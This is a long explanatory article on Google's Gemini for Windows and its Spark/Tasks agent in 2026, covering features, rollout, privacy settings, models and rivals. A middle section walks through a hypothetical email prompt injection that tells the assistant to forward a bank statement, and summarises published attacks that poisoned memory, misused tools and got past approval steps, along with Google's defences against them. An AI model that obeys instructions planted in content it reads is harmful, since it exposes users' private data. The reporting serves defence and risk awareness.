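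Malinowski advised readers not to install it. After a short time with the app, Malinowski found that simple jobs in Google's own services, such as deleting emails or pointing out files, barely worked, and that the assistant asked many questions but achieved little. Malinowski also found the choice of outside services disappointing compared with ChatGPT's plugins, disliked having to subscribe for some of the advertised features, and went back to the browser version. PCWorld titled its own hands-on "I tried the Gemini app for Windows. It wasted my time".

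Malinowski's test was brief, and the article does not give the exact requests or the number of attempts. The trouble locating files is the more serious failure because it directly contradicts Google's promise in its launch post that Gemini could pull information from Gmail and Drive. The post does not describe deleting mail, and it is sensible, up to a point, for an assistant to ask questions before it deletes something.

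Most of these complaints would apply to Gemini in a browser too. Google's servers hold the mail and files and run the model, so a request that fails in the Windows app should fail in much the same way on the website. Malinowski's return to the browser would not fix the failures, but it makes sense because it would leave one fewer program installed. TechRadar's enthusiasm is compatible with these complaints because its writer valued opening Gemini quickly, which a keyboard shortcut helps with. Malinowski wanted Gemini to finish a job once it was open, which a shortcut doesn't affect.

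## May to November 2026: the agent, from Spark to Tasks

Google announced Gemini Spark, an agent, on 19 May 2026, almost four months before the Windows app. According to Google's release notes, a group of testers got Spark that day, and adult Ultra subscribers in the United States were to follow within weeks. Users can give Spark a job and close the app while Gemini works on it.

### How the agent works

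Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, a help article, describes the agent as it was in August, shortly before the Windows release. A job runs roughly like this:

1. The user states a goal in plain words, such as planning a business trip to London, and can attach files.
2. Gemini breaks the goal into steps. A panel beside the conversation marks each step as completed, current or planned, and lists the files Gemini has read or changed.
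3. Gemini collects information from the services the user has connected, such as Gmail and Drive, and from earlier chats and the web.
4. If it has to use a website, it opens a remote browser, which runs on Google's computers. It can also write and run code on a remote computer, for example to work through a large table.
5. Before certain actions, it stops and asks the user to approve them.

The actions in step 5 include sending a message, changing the user's data, buying something and submitting a web form. When a site asks for a password or card number, Gemini may ask the user to take control of the remote browser, type the details into the page and hand control back. Google advises against typing them into the chat. The user can also take over or stop the job at any time.

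On its download page in December, Google promised that users could approve "every action with one tap". The help article says only that the experimental feature is designed to ask before "certain actions", and it warns that the safeguards do not cover every risk. Reading is not among the actions it lists, so Gemini may read dozens of emails before it first asks for approval.

Because the work happens on Google's servers, it can continue after the user shuts down the PC. But the remote browser may not be signed in to the user's accounts, and a job that reaches a login page waits until the user returns. Spark can instead use Chrome on the user's computer, where the user is already signed in to many sites. The user has to give permission in Chrome the first time, and again in Spark for each job that involves browsing. The computer and Chrome then have to keep running, though Spark may switch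 to the remote browser if either shuts down. In August, Google offered this option only to people using Spark inside desktop Chrome, so a job started in the Windows app would presumably use the remote browser.

The agent can take a fixed set of actions in Google's own services. In Gmail it can search, summarise, draft, forward and label email. In Calendar it can create, move and cancel events. In Drive it can search, read, rename and delete files, and it can also create or edit documents, spreadsheets and presentations. If Gemini gets something wrong, the user follows a link in its confirmation message and reverses the change by hand.

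That list does not include deleting email, although Google suggests using Spark to archive newsletters and unsubscribe from mailing lists. The omission may explain why Gemini barely managed to delete messages in Malinowski's September test of the Windows app. It does not explain why Gemini also had trouble pointing out files, a task that Google does list.

An account can have up to 15 tasks running at once. Each task counts towards the user's general Gemini allowance, and complicated requests use more of it.

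### Schedules and skills

A schedule starts a task at a set time or when something happens. One of Google's examples is a daily news update at 8 am. In another, Gemini detects that the user's flight is late, tells them and proposes a new itinerary. From 30 June, users could also ask Spark to watch news sites, social media, share prices, shops, weather and sport, according to Google's *Gemini Spark updates*. For instance, a user could receive a financial report once a share reached a certain price.

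Approval matters more for schedules because the user may not be watching when one runs. Google warns that a user who is offline may be unable to stop an unintended action, and advises against scheduling anything sensitive. A schedule fails to run if 15 tasks are already in progress. Gemini's ordinary chats have a separate feature called scheduled actions.

A skill is a saved set of instructions for a kind of work, such as how a company words its customer emails. Gemini can use several at once. For example, it could combine a skill for travel bookings with one for writing in Gmail to rebook a hotel room and send a confirmation. On 30 September, Google brought skills to ordinary Gemini chats for adults worldwide, according to *Gemini Spark Updates & Release Notes* (2026) on Releasebot, a site that reproduces Google's notes. Google plans to replace Gems, its older customised versions of Gemini,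 with skills and will convert existing Gems automatically.

### Connecting outside services

Google added outside services to Spark over the summer. Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026) lists Canva, Instacart and OpenTable as added on 1 July, and Dropbox and the property site Zillow on 7 July. With these, Spark could design a flyer, order groceries or reserve a table without using each company's website in a browser.

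Since 29 June, Spark has supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets users connect services that Google has not added itself. Anthropic published MCP in 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI systems to other software. The operator of a service runs an MCP server, a program that gives the AI system a list of available actions and carries out the ones it requests. A small firm's stock system might offer two actions, "look up an item" and "place an order". Once the user gives Gemini the server's web address, Spark can use both in a task.

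By 13 October, users could connect more than 40 apps and services to Gemini from a new menu called Customise. The menu came to the Windows and Mac apps at the same time, for both free and paying users. But most of the services worked only in English in the United States, so Windows users elsewhere might find few of them.

### Who could use the agent

Google extended access to the agent in steps, based on the user's country and plan. The agent was limited to adults throughout. PPC Land reviewed Google's support pages in July and found that the agent also required a personal Google account, not a work or school one, and that users had to leave on Keep Activity, the setting that saves Gemini activity.

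| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 19 May | Testers, with Ultra subscribers in the United States to follow |
| 17 June | Most countries with Gemini, but not Australia, Canada, the European Economic Area (EEA), Hong Kong, India, Japan, Nigeria, South Korea, Switzerland or the UK |
| 30 June | Gemini for Mac, for Ultra subscribers, in English |
| 14 July | Ultra subscribers in all Gemini languages, everywhere with Gemini except the EEA, Nigeria, Switzerland and the UK |
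| 16 July | Pro subscribers in the United States, in English |
| 10 September | Gemini for Windows, for subscribers, where available |
| 17 November | Free in Australia, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States |
| 2 December | Free in 184 more countries and territories |

*Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced the free version, which runs on a model called Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The first six countries with free access were the United States and five that had been on the list of exclusions in June. The November change removed the biggest cost for Windows users in those six countries, who had needed a paid plan.

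Schedules on free accounts run at most once a day, according to Kowalski (2026) in *Gemini Tasks Is Now Free in 190 Countries*. That is enough for a morning summary of new mail but not for an hourly price check.

Europeans could install Gemini for Windows from the first day, but PPC Land pointed out that Google had not said whether users in Frankfurt, Zurich or London would get the Spark agent in it. They almost certainly would not, because Google's exclusions had applied to whole countries, regardless of device. The December expansion still excluded the EEA (Kárník, 2026, *Agent Gemini Tasks je nově zdarma ve 190 zemích*), and Kowalski reports that the UK is still excluded too.

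*Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026) attributes the delay to European privacy rules. This explanation is plausible for an agent that reads private mail, but Simons does not cite Google for it. Woodward wrote only that the team hoped to enable Europe "next" and gave no date.

### How Spark became Tasks

In October Google began to drop the name Spark. In the Gemini phone app, it moved the agent from a side menu to the home screen, behind a button marked "Task". A message in the app read "a new home for Spark". Kerns (2026), in *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier*, found the button on Android and iOS on 14 October but not on the website. A month earlier, Google had labelled the button "Assign" in an unfinished version. The redesign also put chats and tasks into a single history, with a separate "Scheduled" page.

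The new name describes what the agent does more clearly, but Google already had a to-do list program called Google Tasks. Spark could connect to that program from June, so a user can now ask Tasks in Gemini to add an item to Google Tasks. Android Authority filed its November report on the agent under its heading for Google Tasks.

Google advertised Gemini Spark for Windows on its download page at launch. By 3 December, it instead told desktop users to "flip to Task" for longer jobs. It did not limit this option to the Mac, so the agent remained part of the Windows app under its new name.

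### Local files on Windows

Android Authority wrote on launch day that the Windows app would let Spark work with files on the computer once the user had enabled access. Google's download page that day listed connecting local folders to Spark as a feature of the Mac app.

Google is the better authority on its own program, and Android Authority, which did not describe trying the feature, probably assumed that the Windows version matched the Mac one. Google's August help article does not settle the question, because it predates the Windows app and lists only the phone apps, the Mac app and the website as places to use Spark. The December download page is more useful because it still listed work on local files with Tasks under macOS and described further native features for Windows as a future addition.

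The agent in Gemini for Windows therefore had no documented access to local folders at launch, and still had none in early December. A user can upload a file to Gemini, but the agent then has only a copy on Google's servers and cannot rename the original, move it or detect changes to it.

Remote control is also limited to the Mac. Since 14 July, users have been able to send a task from another device to the Gemini app on a Mac. In Google's example, a person away from their desk asks Gemini to find a sales report on the Mac, pull out the total revenue and email it. On Windows, users can start a task on one device and check it on another, but the task can use only what is online.

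### A project summary on Windows, and a Downloads folder on the Mac

A user in charge of an office move might need the kind of project summary that Pettigrew suggested, for a meeting on Monday:

1. The user opens Gemini, switches from Chat to Task and asks for a one-page summary of the move, based on emails since October and a folder in Google Drive. The user also wants an email to the team with the summary attached.
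2. Gemini shows its plan. This is a good moment to correct it, for example if it intends to search for "office" and would pick up hundreds of unrelated messages.
3. It searches Gmail for the discussions with the landlord and the removal firm, and reads the budget and floor plan in Drive. It can also read comments that colleagues have left on the documents.
4. It writes the summary as a new Google document. The list of files in the side panel tells the user which documents it relied on.
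5. It drafts the email and asks for approval. The user notices that the summary gives an old moving date, corrects it and approves the message.

The PC does very little in this example. The user could start the job on a laptop, shut the lid and approve the email from a phone.

Gemini is weakest with anything outside Google's services. If the removal firm's latest quote is a PDF in the Windows Downloads folder, Gemini will not find it and may put an older price from Gmail in the summary. The user has to know that the PDF matters and upload it.

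On a Mac, the user could let Gemini tidy the Downloads folder itself. 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark rolling out to macOS app for local tasks, automation* (2026) describes the controls:

1. The user adds Downloads to the app's connected folders. Gemini gets access to the folders the user has chosen and can lose it again at any time.
2. The user asks Gemini to sort the PDFs into folders by subject, and to show its plan before it moves anything.
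3. Gemini proposes folders for invoices, contracts and manuals. The user moves one misplaced file in the plan and tells Gemini to continue.
4. Gemini moves the files on the Mac's own disk. By default, if it cannot back up a file first, it stops and asks whether to carry on.

The Mac has to be awake for this, and the app has a setting that stops it from sleeping. The same connection would help with the office move, since Gemini could take the quote straight from Downloads and add it to a budget spreadsheet in Google Sheets.

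A Windows user could upload the PDFs and ask Gemini to suggest folders and file names, but would have to create the folders and move each file by hand, which is most of the work for a folder of 200 files. Anthropic's Cowork had been able to do the whole job for paying Claude users on Windows since February.

### Payments, phone calls, texts and email

On 17 November, along with free access, Google added ways for the agent to deal with shops and other businesses, and new ways for people to give it work. All of them started in the United States.

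The payment feature can watch for a product to come back into stock or fall in price. The user names the item and a maximum price. When Gemini finds the item within budget, it prepares the purchase and sends an itemised summary, and the user approves the purchase with a tap and a check on the device. Google Pay then uses a single-use virtual card, so the shop does not receive the real card number. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, reports that the system uses Visa and Mastercard tokens, which stand in for the card number, and the Agent Payments Protocol standard.

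Gemini can also phone businesses to compare quotes, check stock or book an appointment. The user approves a plan for the call before Gemini dials, and gets a summary and full transcript afterwards. Gemini can call several shops at once. It identifies itself as an AI assistant and does not give out payment details. Google does not offer calls in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska.

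Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, retells Woodward's example of a minivan with a warning light. Gemini called two nearby dealerships and found a service appointment that fitted Woodward's calendar. Woodward, the executive in charge of the product, chose this single success, and Google gave no figures for how often such calls work. According to Rijo, Google acknowledges that the agent makes mistakes and sometimes leaves the last click to the user.

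Businesses can also opt out of Gemini's calls. Steele notes that Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping assistant from its site and that United Airlines has announced restrictions on AI agents. An agent that can shop at only some stores may miss the best price.

The other two additions let people assign tasks without opening Gemini. After verifying a phone number, a user can text Gemini from Google Messages or iMessage, for example to send a photo of a school flyer and have the dates added to Google Calendar. The user can reply to change the instructions while Gemini is still working. Users can also forward an email to Gemini's own address. Gemini replies only to the person who forwarded it, with a link to review the result.

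Google's notes do not mention the Windows app for any of these features, but a PC user can still reach some of them:

| Feature | Where Google offers it | On a Windows PC |
|---|---|---|
| Paying with Google Pay | Website, Android and iOS | On the website; Google does not list the desktop app |
| Phone calls | Most US states, no device named | Probably in the app, but Google has not confirmed it |
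| Requests by text | Google Messages and iMessage, with a US number | From the user's phone |
| Requests by email | Gmail, Apple Mail and Outlook | From a mail program or website, without the Gemini app |

Calls probably work in the Windows app, since the user requests them and reads the transcript in an ordinary Gemini conversation, and the app's window closely resembles the website. Payment is less certain because Google's list of supported platforms omits both desktop apps.

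Email may be the most useful addition for office workers who use Outlook. An American user with a personal Google account can now forward a supplier's email and its attached PDF from Outlook and ask Gemini to add the delivery dates to Google Calendar, without saving or uploading the file first.

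## What the app can reach, and the risks to the user's data

When someone asks Gemini for Windows to find a supplier's price in Gmail, the question, the relevant emails and the answer all pass through Google's servers. Google already had the emails, but the chat now holds a copy of whatever Gemini quoted from them. Deleting the original email does not delete that copy.

### What reaches Google

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated on 13 October 2026, covers much more than the words a user types. The company collects:

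- prompts, uploaded files, photos and any screens the user shares
- Gemini's answers, and a record of the steps it took to produce them
- content from connected apps, such as emails, files and calendar events
- technical details, including device identifiers, the operating system and crash reports
- the user's general location, from the internet address or from the home and work addresses in the Google account
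- for the agent, page content from the remote browser and the cookies that keep the user signed in to websites

Some of the data the app can reach belongs to other people. For example, a summary of a colleague's email contains the colleague's information, and the colleague has no say in whether Gemini reads the email.

Gemini for Windows lacks the Mac app's screen sharing, so it gets an image of the screen only if the user uploads one. A screenshot can include things the user didn't mean to send, such as a chat notification, and Google uses its Lens technology to read the text in uploaded images.

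The notice may not cover the Windows app. Google says "Gemini Apps" include only the products on a list, which it last updated on 26 October. The list includes the Mac app, Android Auto and Google TV, but not the Windows app, which was more than six weeks old by then. This is probably an oversight, since Google includes the Windows app in the same help centre as the others. The settings described below belong to the account, so they should apply to chats from a PC too.

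### Keep Activity

On a personal account, the most important setting is Keep Activity. While it is on, Google saves the user's chats and can use them to improve its services, including by training its AI models. Google deletes the chats after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion.

Human reviewers, including staff at outside companies, also read some of the chats. They judge whether Gemini's answers were inaccurate, harmful or poor, and suggest better ones. Google removes the link to the user's account before it sends a chat to an outside company, but the chat can still identify people if, for example, the user pasted in a contract with names on it. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

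Google therefore tells users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. This advice is hard to follow in an app that Google promotes for working with emails and documents. A project summary drawn from Gmail and Drive could easily contain a salary or an unannounced price.

With Keep Activity off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and does not train its models on them, though reviewers may still see them for safety reasons. If the user reports a bad answer, however, Google can collect the last 24 hours of chats with the report, including uploads and material from connected apps. It can keep what reviewers have seen for up to three years.

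Turning Keep Activity off also cuts Gemini off from Gmail and Drive. As Google describes it, someone with a personal account cannot let Gemini search their mail and also keep those chats out of training. Google does not train on temporary chats, which do not appear in the user's history, but these chats also cannot use connected apps that need Keep Activity. Turning Keep Activity back on restores Gemini's access to all the apps it had before, so anyone who does this for a single job should check the list of connected apps.

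The agent works only with Keep Activity on. Google gives no reason in its notice, but an obvious practical one is that a task scheduled for next month needs instructions that last longer than 72 hours. This explains why Google has to store the chats, but not why it has to train on them. Google stores business customers' chats for 18 months without training on them.

The agent's remote computer also saves code and notes about the user's tasks, and these files can include sensitive details from connected apps. Turning off Keep Activity does not delete the files or the remote browser's cookies. The user has to clear them separately in the Task settings, and doing so also signs the remote browser out of every website.

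### Work and school accounts

Organisations that pay for Workspace, Google's package of office services, get different terms. Most Workspace editions include Gemini as what Google calls a core service. According to *Turn the Gemini App on or off*, a Google help page for administrators, nobody reviews these users' chats or trains models on them outside the organisation without permission.

A few Workspace editions, such as Essentials Starter and Workspace Individual, offer Gemini only as an "additional service". Google applies its consumer terms to that service, and reviewers may read the chats. A work address therefore doesn't guarantee the stronger protection, but an employee can ask the administrator which kind of service the company has.

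| | Personal account, Keep Activity on | Personal account, Keep Activity off | Work account, core service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default storage | 18 months | 72 hours | 18 months |
| Training of Google's models | Yes | Only with feedback | Not without permission |
| Human review | Some chats | For safety, or with feedback | Not without permission |
| Gmail and Drive | If the user connects them | No | If the administrator allows it |

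Administrators can control a good deal:

- **Access.** They can turn Gemini on or off for everyone or for particular departments.
- **Google apps.** Google lets them decide whether Gemini may use Gmail, Drive and other services.
- **History.** They can save conversations for 3, 18 or 36 months, or turn history off. Google may then still keep a chat for up to 72 hours, and Gemini loses access to the Workspace apps.
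- **Deletion.** They can decide whether employees may delete chats.
- **Location.** Customers with certain editions can require Google to store Gemini data in the European Union or the United States.

Some editions also include Vault, Google's tool for keeping records that a company may need in a legal dispute. If an employee deletes a chat that Vault is set to retain, the chat disappears from the employee's view, but administrators can still search it.

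Google announced the Vault controls for Gemini "on web and mobile" before the Windows app existed. They probably cover Windows chats too, since those are saved in the same history. A company legally required to keep records should still check this with a test chat before letting staff install the app.

None of these controls helps if an employee signs in to Gemini on a work PC with a personal account. Employees who wanted to use the agent had a reason to do this, because in July Google offered it only to personal accounts. To prevent this, a company has to manage the PC itself, for example by blocking the app's installation.

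### How an email can give Gemini an instruction

Privacy settings limit what Google does with a user's data. They do nothing about prompt injection, in which someone else's text misleads the assistant. It could happen like this:

1. A stranger sends an email that looks like an invoice. One sentence in it is meant for an AI assistant and asks it to forward the user's latest bank statement to another address.
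2. The next morning the user, who has not opened the invoice, asks Gemini to summarise the week's mail.
3. Gemini retrieves the emails. The user's request and the stranger's sentence both reach the model as text, and the model has to work out which of them is an instruction it should follow.
4. If it gets this right, it reports that an invoice arrived. If it gets it wrong, it starts looking for the bank statement.

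A language model learns to tell instructions from other text, but it has no firm boundary between them and can mistake one for the other. An ordinary program would not make this mistake, because its code is separate from the documents it opens.

The damage depends on what else the assistant can do. An assistant that only writes summaries could mislead the user, perhaps by passing on a false warning, but one that can also send mail, as Google's agent can, could email the statement to someone else. The agent's approval step then relies on the user to notice that something is wrong.

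### What researchers have shown

Researchers have tested Gemini in Gmail, on the web and on phones, and Google has tested the model in isolation. None of these tests used the Windows app, which had not yet been released. An attack that arrives by email should work much the same way on any device, because Gemini reads the mail on Google's servers.

The simplest case involved Gmail's button for summarising an email. Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025) describes a flaw that a researcher reported to 0din, Mozilla's programme for rewarding people who find weaknesses in AI systems. Gemini followed an instruction hidden in the email and added the attacker's text to its summary. The attacker didn't need a link or attachment, which people have learned to distrust. Readers may also trust a summary from Gemini more than a message from a stranger.

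*Invitation Is All You Need*, a 2025 study by Nassi and colleagues, describes 14 attack scenarios against Gemini on the web, Gemini on phones and Google Assistant, according to its abstract (reproduced in Schneier, 2025, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*). The attack instructions arrived in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. According to The Decoder, the researchers got Gemini to leak sensitive data and control physical devices in the home.

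The abstract sorts the attacks into five classes: affecting only the current conversation, planting false information in Gemini's long-term memory, misusing Gemini's tools, starting other agents, and opening apps. An attack on memory that begins on a phone can also affect Gemini on a PC, because Gemini's memory is shared across the devices on a user's account.

These demonstrations by specialists show that the attacks were possible in 2025, but not how often criminals tried them or how many users they would have affected.

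In June 2026 the security company SafeBreach published a newer example. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*, reported that messages arriving as Android notifications could take over Gemini. The attack could, for example, switch smart-home devices on or off and change phone numbers in the user's contacts. According to *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, SafeBreach had told Google about the problem in August 2025, and Google reduced the risk in mid-November by improving its filters for malicious content.

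SafeBreach's attack could make Gemini treat an action as approved when the user had not knowingly approved it. This undermined the approval step, which is meant to protect the user even after an attack has manipulated the model. Google has not documented any feature that lets Gemini for Windows read the PC's notifications, so the attack probably cannot reach the app that way.

### Google's defences

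Google uses five layers of protection, which The Hacker News (2025) also explained when the company first described them in June 2025. Applied to the false invoice, they would work roughly as follows:

1. Separate AI models, trained to recognise malicious instructions, check the email and try to filter out the sentence about the bank statement.
2. Google adds markers to text from outside sources, to remind Gemini to keep to the user's request.
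3. The system removes suspicious web addresses and stops Gemini's answer from loading images from outside sites.
4. If Gemini still tries to forward the statement, it has to ask the user first.
5. Google notifies the user when it has blocked something.

When these defences act, Gemini may leave out the suspicious material or decline to answer at all, according to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*. One malicious email could therefore leave the user without a summary of the week, though that is much better than exposing the bank statement.

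The fourth layer depends partly on the user's choices. For some actions, the user can choose "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" or "Always allow". "Always allow" saves a lot of clicking, but it also removes the pause in which the user might notice a strange request.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's AI research laboratory, Google DeepMind, tested how well Gemini itself resists these attacks. In a situation much like the invoice example, text planted in an email was meant to make Gemini send out the user's private information. Automated attackers wrote the text and revised it based on Gemini's responses. This is a harder test than a fixed list of known attacks, because a defence can stop every attack on a list and still fail against a new one.

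The paper covers Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5. A combination of defences reduced the attackers' success rate to 6.2%.

A 6.2% success rate is still high for attacks by email, because sending email costs almost nothing. If each hostile email had an independent 6.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 worked would be about 72%. The real figure would probably be lower, since a filter that catches one email is likely to catch others like it.

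The test also left out most of the five layers. DeepMind attacked the model alone, without the surrounding filters and approval steps, so the finished product should stop some attacks that the model did not. Google has also replaced these models since then. The 6.2% is evidence that training and added defences did not remove the problem in 2025, but it can't be used to estimate the risk in the Windows app today.

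Google has not published a newer rate. Gavish (2026), a member of Google's AI security team, wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google looks for new attacks using its own specialists, automated tools and paid outside researchers. It then generates variations on each attack, retrains its defences on some of them and tests the results on the rest. It also runs simulated attacks on Gmail and Docs with a defence switched on and then off, to measure the defence's effect.

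This is a sensible way to test a defence, and it covers the products people use, which DeepMind's test did not. Gavish reports that training Gemini to ignore planted instructions has made attacks succeed less often, but does not say how often they still succeed. The only figure in the post is a 75% boost in generating artificial test data, which reflects Google's effort but doesn't show how safe a user's mailbox is.

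Services that users add themselves through MCP are riskier because Google does not monitor or secure them. Google warns that connecting one may expose the user's data, passwords and accounts. Adding such a service calls for about as much trust in its operator as installing a program on the PC does in its maker.

The most reliable protection is to limit the data Gemini can reach. Someone who uses the Windows app only to polish drafts and make pictures can disconnect Gmail and Drive in the settings. A hostile email then cannot reach Gemini unless the user pastes or uploads it, and Gemini cannot search the user's mailbox for a bank statement.

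## October to December 2026: updates, rivals and use

On 13 October 2026, about a month after the Windows launch, Google began releasing a new menu and a new AI model in the Gemini app. Mac users also got a coding agent that day. Windows users received the changes Google made to Gemini on every platform, but the Mac was still getting the new tools for working with the computer itself.

### The Customise menu and skills

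Customise, in the left-hand sidebar, puts Gemini's connected apps and skills on one screen. *Gemini is getting a new place to manage apps and skills* (Kerns, 2026) describes its three tabs. Discover suggests things to add, Connectors lists outside services, and Skills offers ready-made instructions and lets users write their own.

Kerns reported on 21 October that the menu was arriving that day. HelenTech's *Gemini アプリに「カスタマイズ」メニューが追加。「スキル」と「コネクタ」を 1 か所で管理* (2026) gives 13 October as the start of a gradual release lasting up to 15 days. Its writer had already had the menu for more than a week, so the earlier date is right, though some people may have waited until late October. Company administrators manage the connections from Google's admin console, so employees may find fewer services than home users do.

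Google kept adding services in November, mostly for Americans. On November 20 it announced grocery ordering from Albertsons, Safeway, Shaw's and Target, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Three days later it added Google Wallet, which let Gemini review a user's spending and suggest which card earns the most cash back.

Google planned to replace Gems, introduced in 2024, with skills in November (Li, 2026, *Gemini app replacing Gems with skills in November*).

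A chemistry test that Google published on 25 November suggests how much a good skill can help. Google asked three models to identify 100 compounds from mass spectrometry data, which records the masses of a molecule's fragments. With internet access but no skills, the lightweight Gemini 3.8 Flash missed more than three-quarters of them, and two stronger, more expensive models missed between a quarter and a third. With specialist skills, all three were right in about 97% of attempts.

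A skill about email style probably won't give an office worker the same improvement. Google's chemistry skills gave the models access to established analysis software, and Google ran the test in its coding agent, Antigravity, rather than in the Gemini app.

### The Gemini 4 models and the plans that include them

Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had announced at the end of September, was the first of the new models to reach the app. Li (2026), in *Gemini app rolling out Gemini 4 Argon to AI Pro and* AI Ultra, dates its release to 13 October. It did not replace the older 3.1 Pro model but joined it in the list of models a user can choose from, according to 石井 (2026), in *新機能11個！2026年10月版「Gemini Drops」*. Three more followed by early December:

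| Model | What Google recommends it for | Plan needed in the Gemini app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Quick work and everyday coding | None |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Harder work at good speed | Google AI Pro or Ultra |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Programming, finance, law and cyber defence | Google AI Pro or Ultra |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | The hardest reasoning and long agent tasks | Google AI Ultra |

The models run on Google's servers, so they should appear in the Windows app without any change to the program on the PC.

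Only Ultra subscribers get Carbon, and in September Ultra cost five times as much as Pro. In one of Google's own tests, which involved extracting data from 1,036 scientific papers, Carbon was only slightly more accurate than Neon. On a scale where 1 means a model found everything and made no errors, Carbon scored 0.65 at about $1.05 a paper, and Neon scored 0.63 at about $0.38. Carbon's lead may be larger on other work, such as long agent tasks, but this result gives a Pro subscriber who has many reports to summarise little reason to upgrade.

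### Antigravity on the Mac

Antigravity was previously a separate app for Mac, Windows and Linux, as Li (2026), in *Google Antigravity is now built into Gemini app for macOS*, explained. On 13 October Google put it inside Gemini for Mac, where it works like this:

1. The user clicks an Antigravity button at the top of the Gemini window and moves from the chat to a coding environment on the Mac.
2. The user describes what to build, perhaps a small program that renames scanned receipts by date. The agent proposes a plan.
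3. Once the user approves the plan, the agent writes the code and tests it in the background.
4. The Mac notifies the user when the result is ready to check.

People who don't program could benefit too, because Antigravity can automate repetitive jobs on the Mac. The integration was not available in Japanese at the end of October, according to 石井, although the Windows app was.

Windows users can install Antigravity as its own program, but they don't have the button that lets them go from a conversation to a working tool without explaining the idea again.

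The separate Antigravity program also gained a "/swarm" command that autumn, which splits one large job among several agents, and a voice mode that lets the user approve routine steps aloud. Actions with serious consequences still require a click, which is a sensible precaution in an office where other people are talking.

### The native features promised for Windows

When Google launched the app, Pettigrew promised more native desktop capabilities over time. Two weeks later there was a hint of what they might be. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini's next desktop upgrade could let it handle tasks across your apps*, relayed a TestingCatalog report that some users were receiving an unfinished Tasks mode on the desktop. It had four notable parts:

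- a switch between ordinary chats and tasks
- settings for computer use, with lists of programs that Gemini may and may not operate
- a more prominent option to start a project from a local folder
- a button for Gemini Live, so that the user could talk to Gemini while it worked

The lists of programs would matter most on Windows. A user could allow Word and Excel but block a banking program or a password manager. Gemini itself could then correct a wrong date in an open report.

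Keverenge had no access to the mode and did not say whether the testers used Windows or a Mac. Google had released the switch by early December, but work on local files was still limited to the Mac.

Google's announcements give no sign that the rest had arrived on Windows. Its 30 October round-up of new features included the Windows app itself, which was then seven weeks old. Its posts from 19 November to 3 December, as collected by Releasebot, mention no features specific to Windows.

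On 2 December Google released Gemini 4 Live, a voice model that starts to answer in 0.39 seconds, compared with more than a second for the previous version. Google made it available to everyone "in Gemini Live in the Gemini app", without naming the devices. The first Mac app lacked Gemini Live, which Google had developed mainly for phones, so it is unclear whether the Windows app has it.

### Rival apps and their access to Google's data

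Google's test closely resembled ChatGPT Work, the agent in OpenAI's July desktop app. Keverenge pointed out that Work also supported live voice during a task. If Google released every part of its test on Windows, it would mostly be catching up with OpenAI.

OpenAI sells advertising in ChatGPT, including on desktop computers, while Google does not sell it in the Gemini app. By the end of August, ChatGPT advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to a Digiday report cited by PPC Land.

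Google sets the terms on which its rivals' agents can read Gmail and Drive, which gives it an advantage that does not depend on the Windows app. On 24 November it announced new rules for outside AI agents that use its Workspace services. From 1 February 2027 these agents must connect through Google's MCP servers, and from 1 April Google will charge developers who choose a higher usage tier for anything above a daily free allowance. Google says more than 99% of active developers fall within the free tier, but an assistant with millions of users might not.

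The security argument for the rules is good. They make agents identify themselves, limit how long developers may store certain data, and let a company's administrators require the user's approval before an outside agent shares information. An employee who uses ChatGPT or Claude on a Windows PC to search a company Drive could therefore see more confirmation requests. Google competes with the companies it is regulating, so how it sets the limits and prices deserves scrutiny.

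### Monthly users and website visits

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 750 million monthly users of the Gemini app on 4 February 2026. The number passed 900 million in May, and Alphabet reported 950 million in its second-quarter results on 22 July, according to PPC Land. Daily users had tripled in a year. The monthly figure does not show how often people use Gemini, because it counts a person who asks one question a month the same as someone who uses it all day.

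All three monthly figures predate Gemini for Windows, so none of them includes use of the app. A later total for Gemini would not show how many people use it on Windows unless Google broke the total down by device. Many of the app's users probably already used Gemini on a phone or in a browser, so installing it on a PC would not increase the total.

The market research company Similarweb measures something else, each assistant's share of visits to generative AI websites. PPC Land reported its figures for the year to May 2026:

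| Assistant | Share at the start | Share in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.4% | 52.7% |
| Gemini | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| Copilot | Between 1.8% and 2.0% throughout | 2.0% |

Claude's share also tripled over the year. Gemini's large gain came before Google had a Windows app, so Gemini did not need a desktop program to grow rapidly.

ChatGPT's share of visits to AI sites fell over the year, but its number of visits still rose if total visits to those sites grew by more than 45%.

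Another research company, Datos, found that AI tools accounted for 1.65% of desktop web visits in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.31% a year earlier. In the European Union and the UK, their share rose from 0.98% to 1.72%. If total browsing stayed about the same, AI visits grew by roughly 26% in the United States and 76% in the EU and UK. One rate is below the 45% and the other is above it, so the Datos figures don't show whether ChatGPT's visits rose or fell.

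### Why web figures miss an installed app

Companies such as Similarweb and Datos estimate traffic from samples of people's web browsing. They can count a visit to Gemini's website in Chrome, but pressing Alt + Space and asking a question in the Windows app creates no browser visit. Similarweb's traffic shares also left out most use of phone apps, according to PPC Land.

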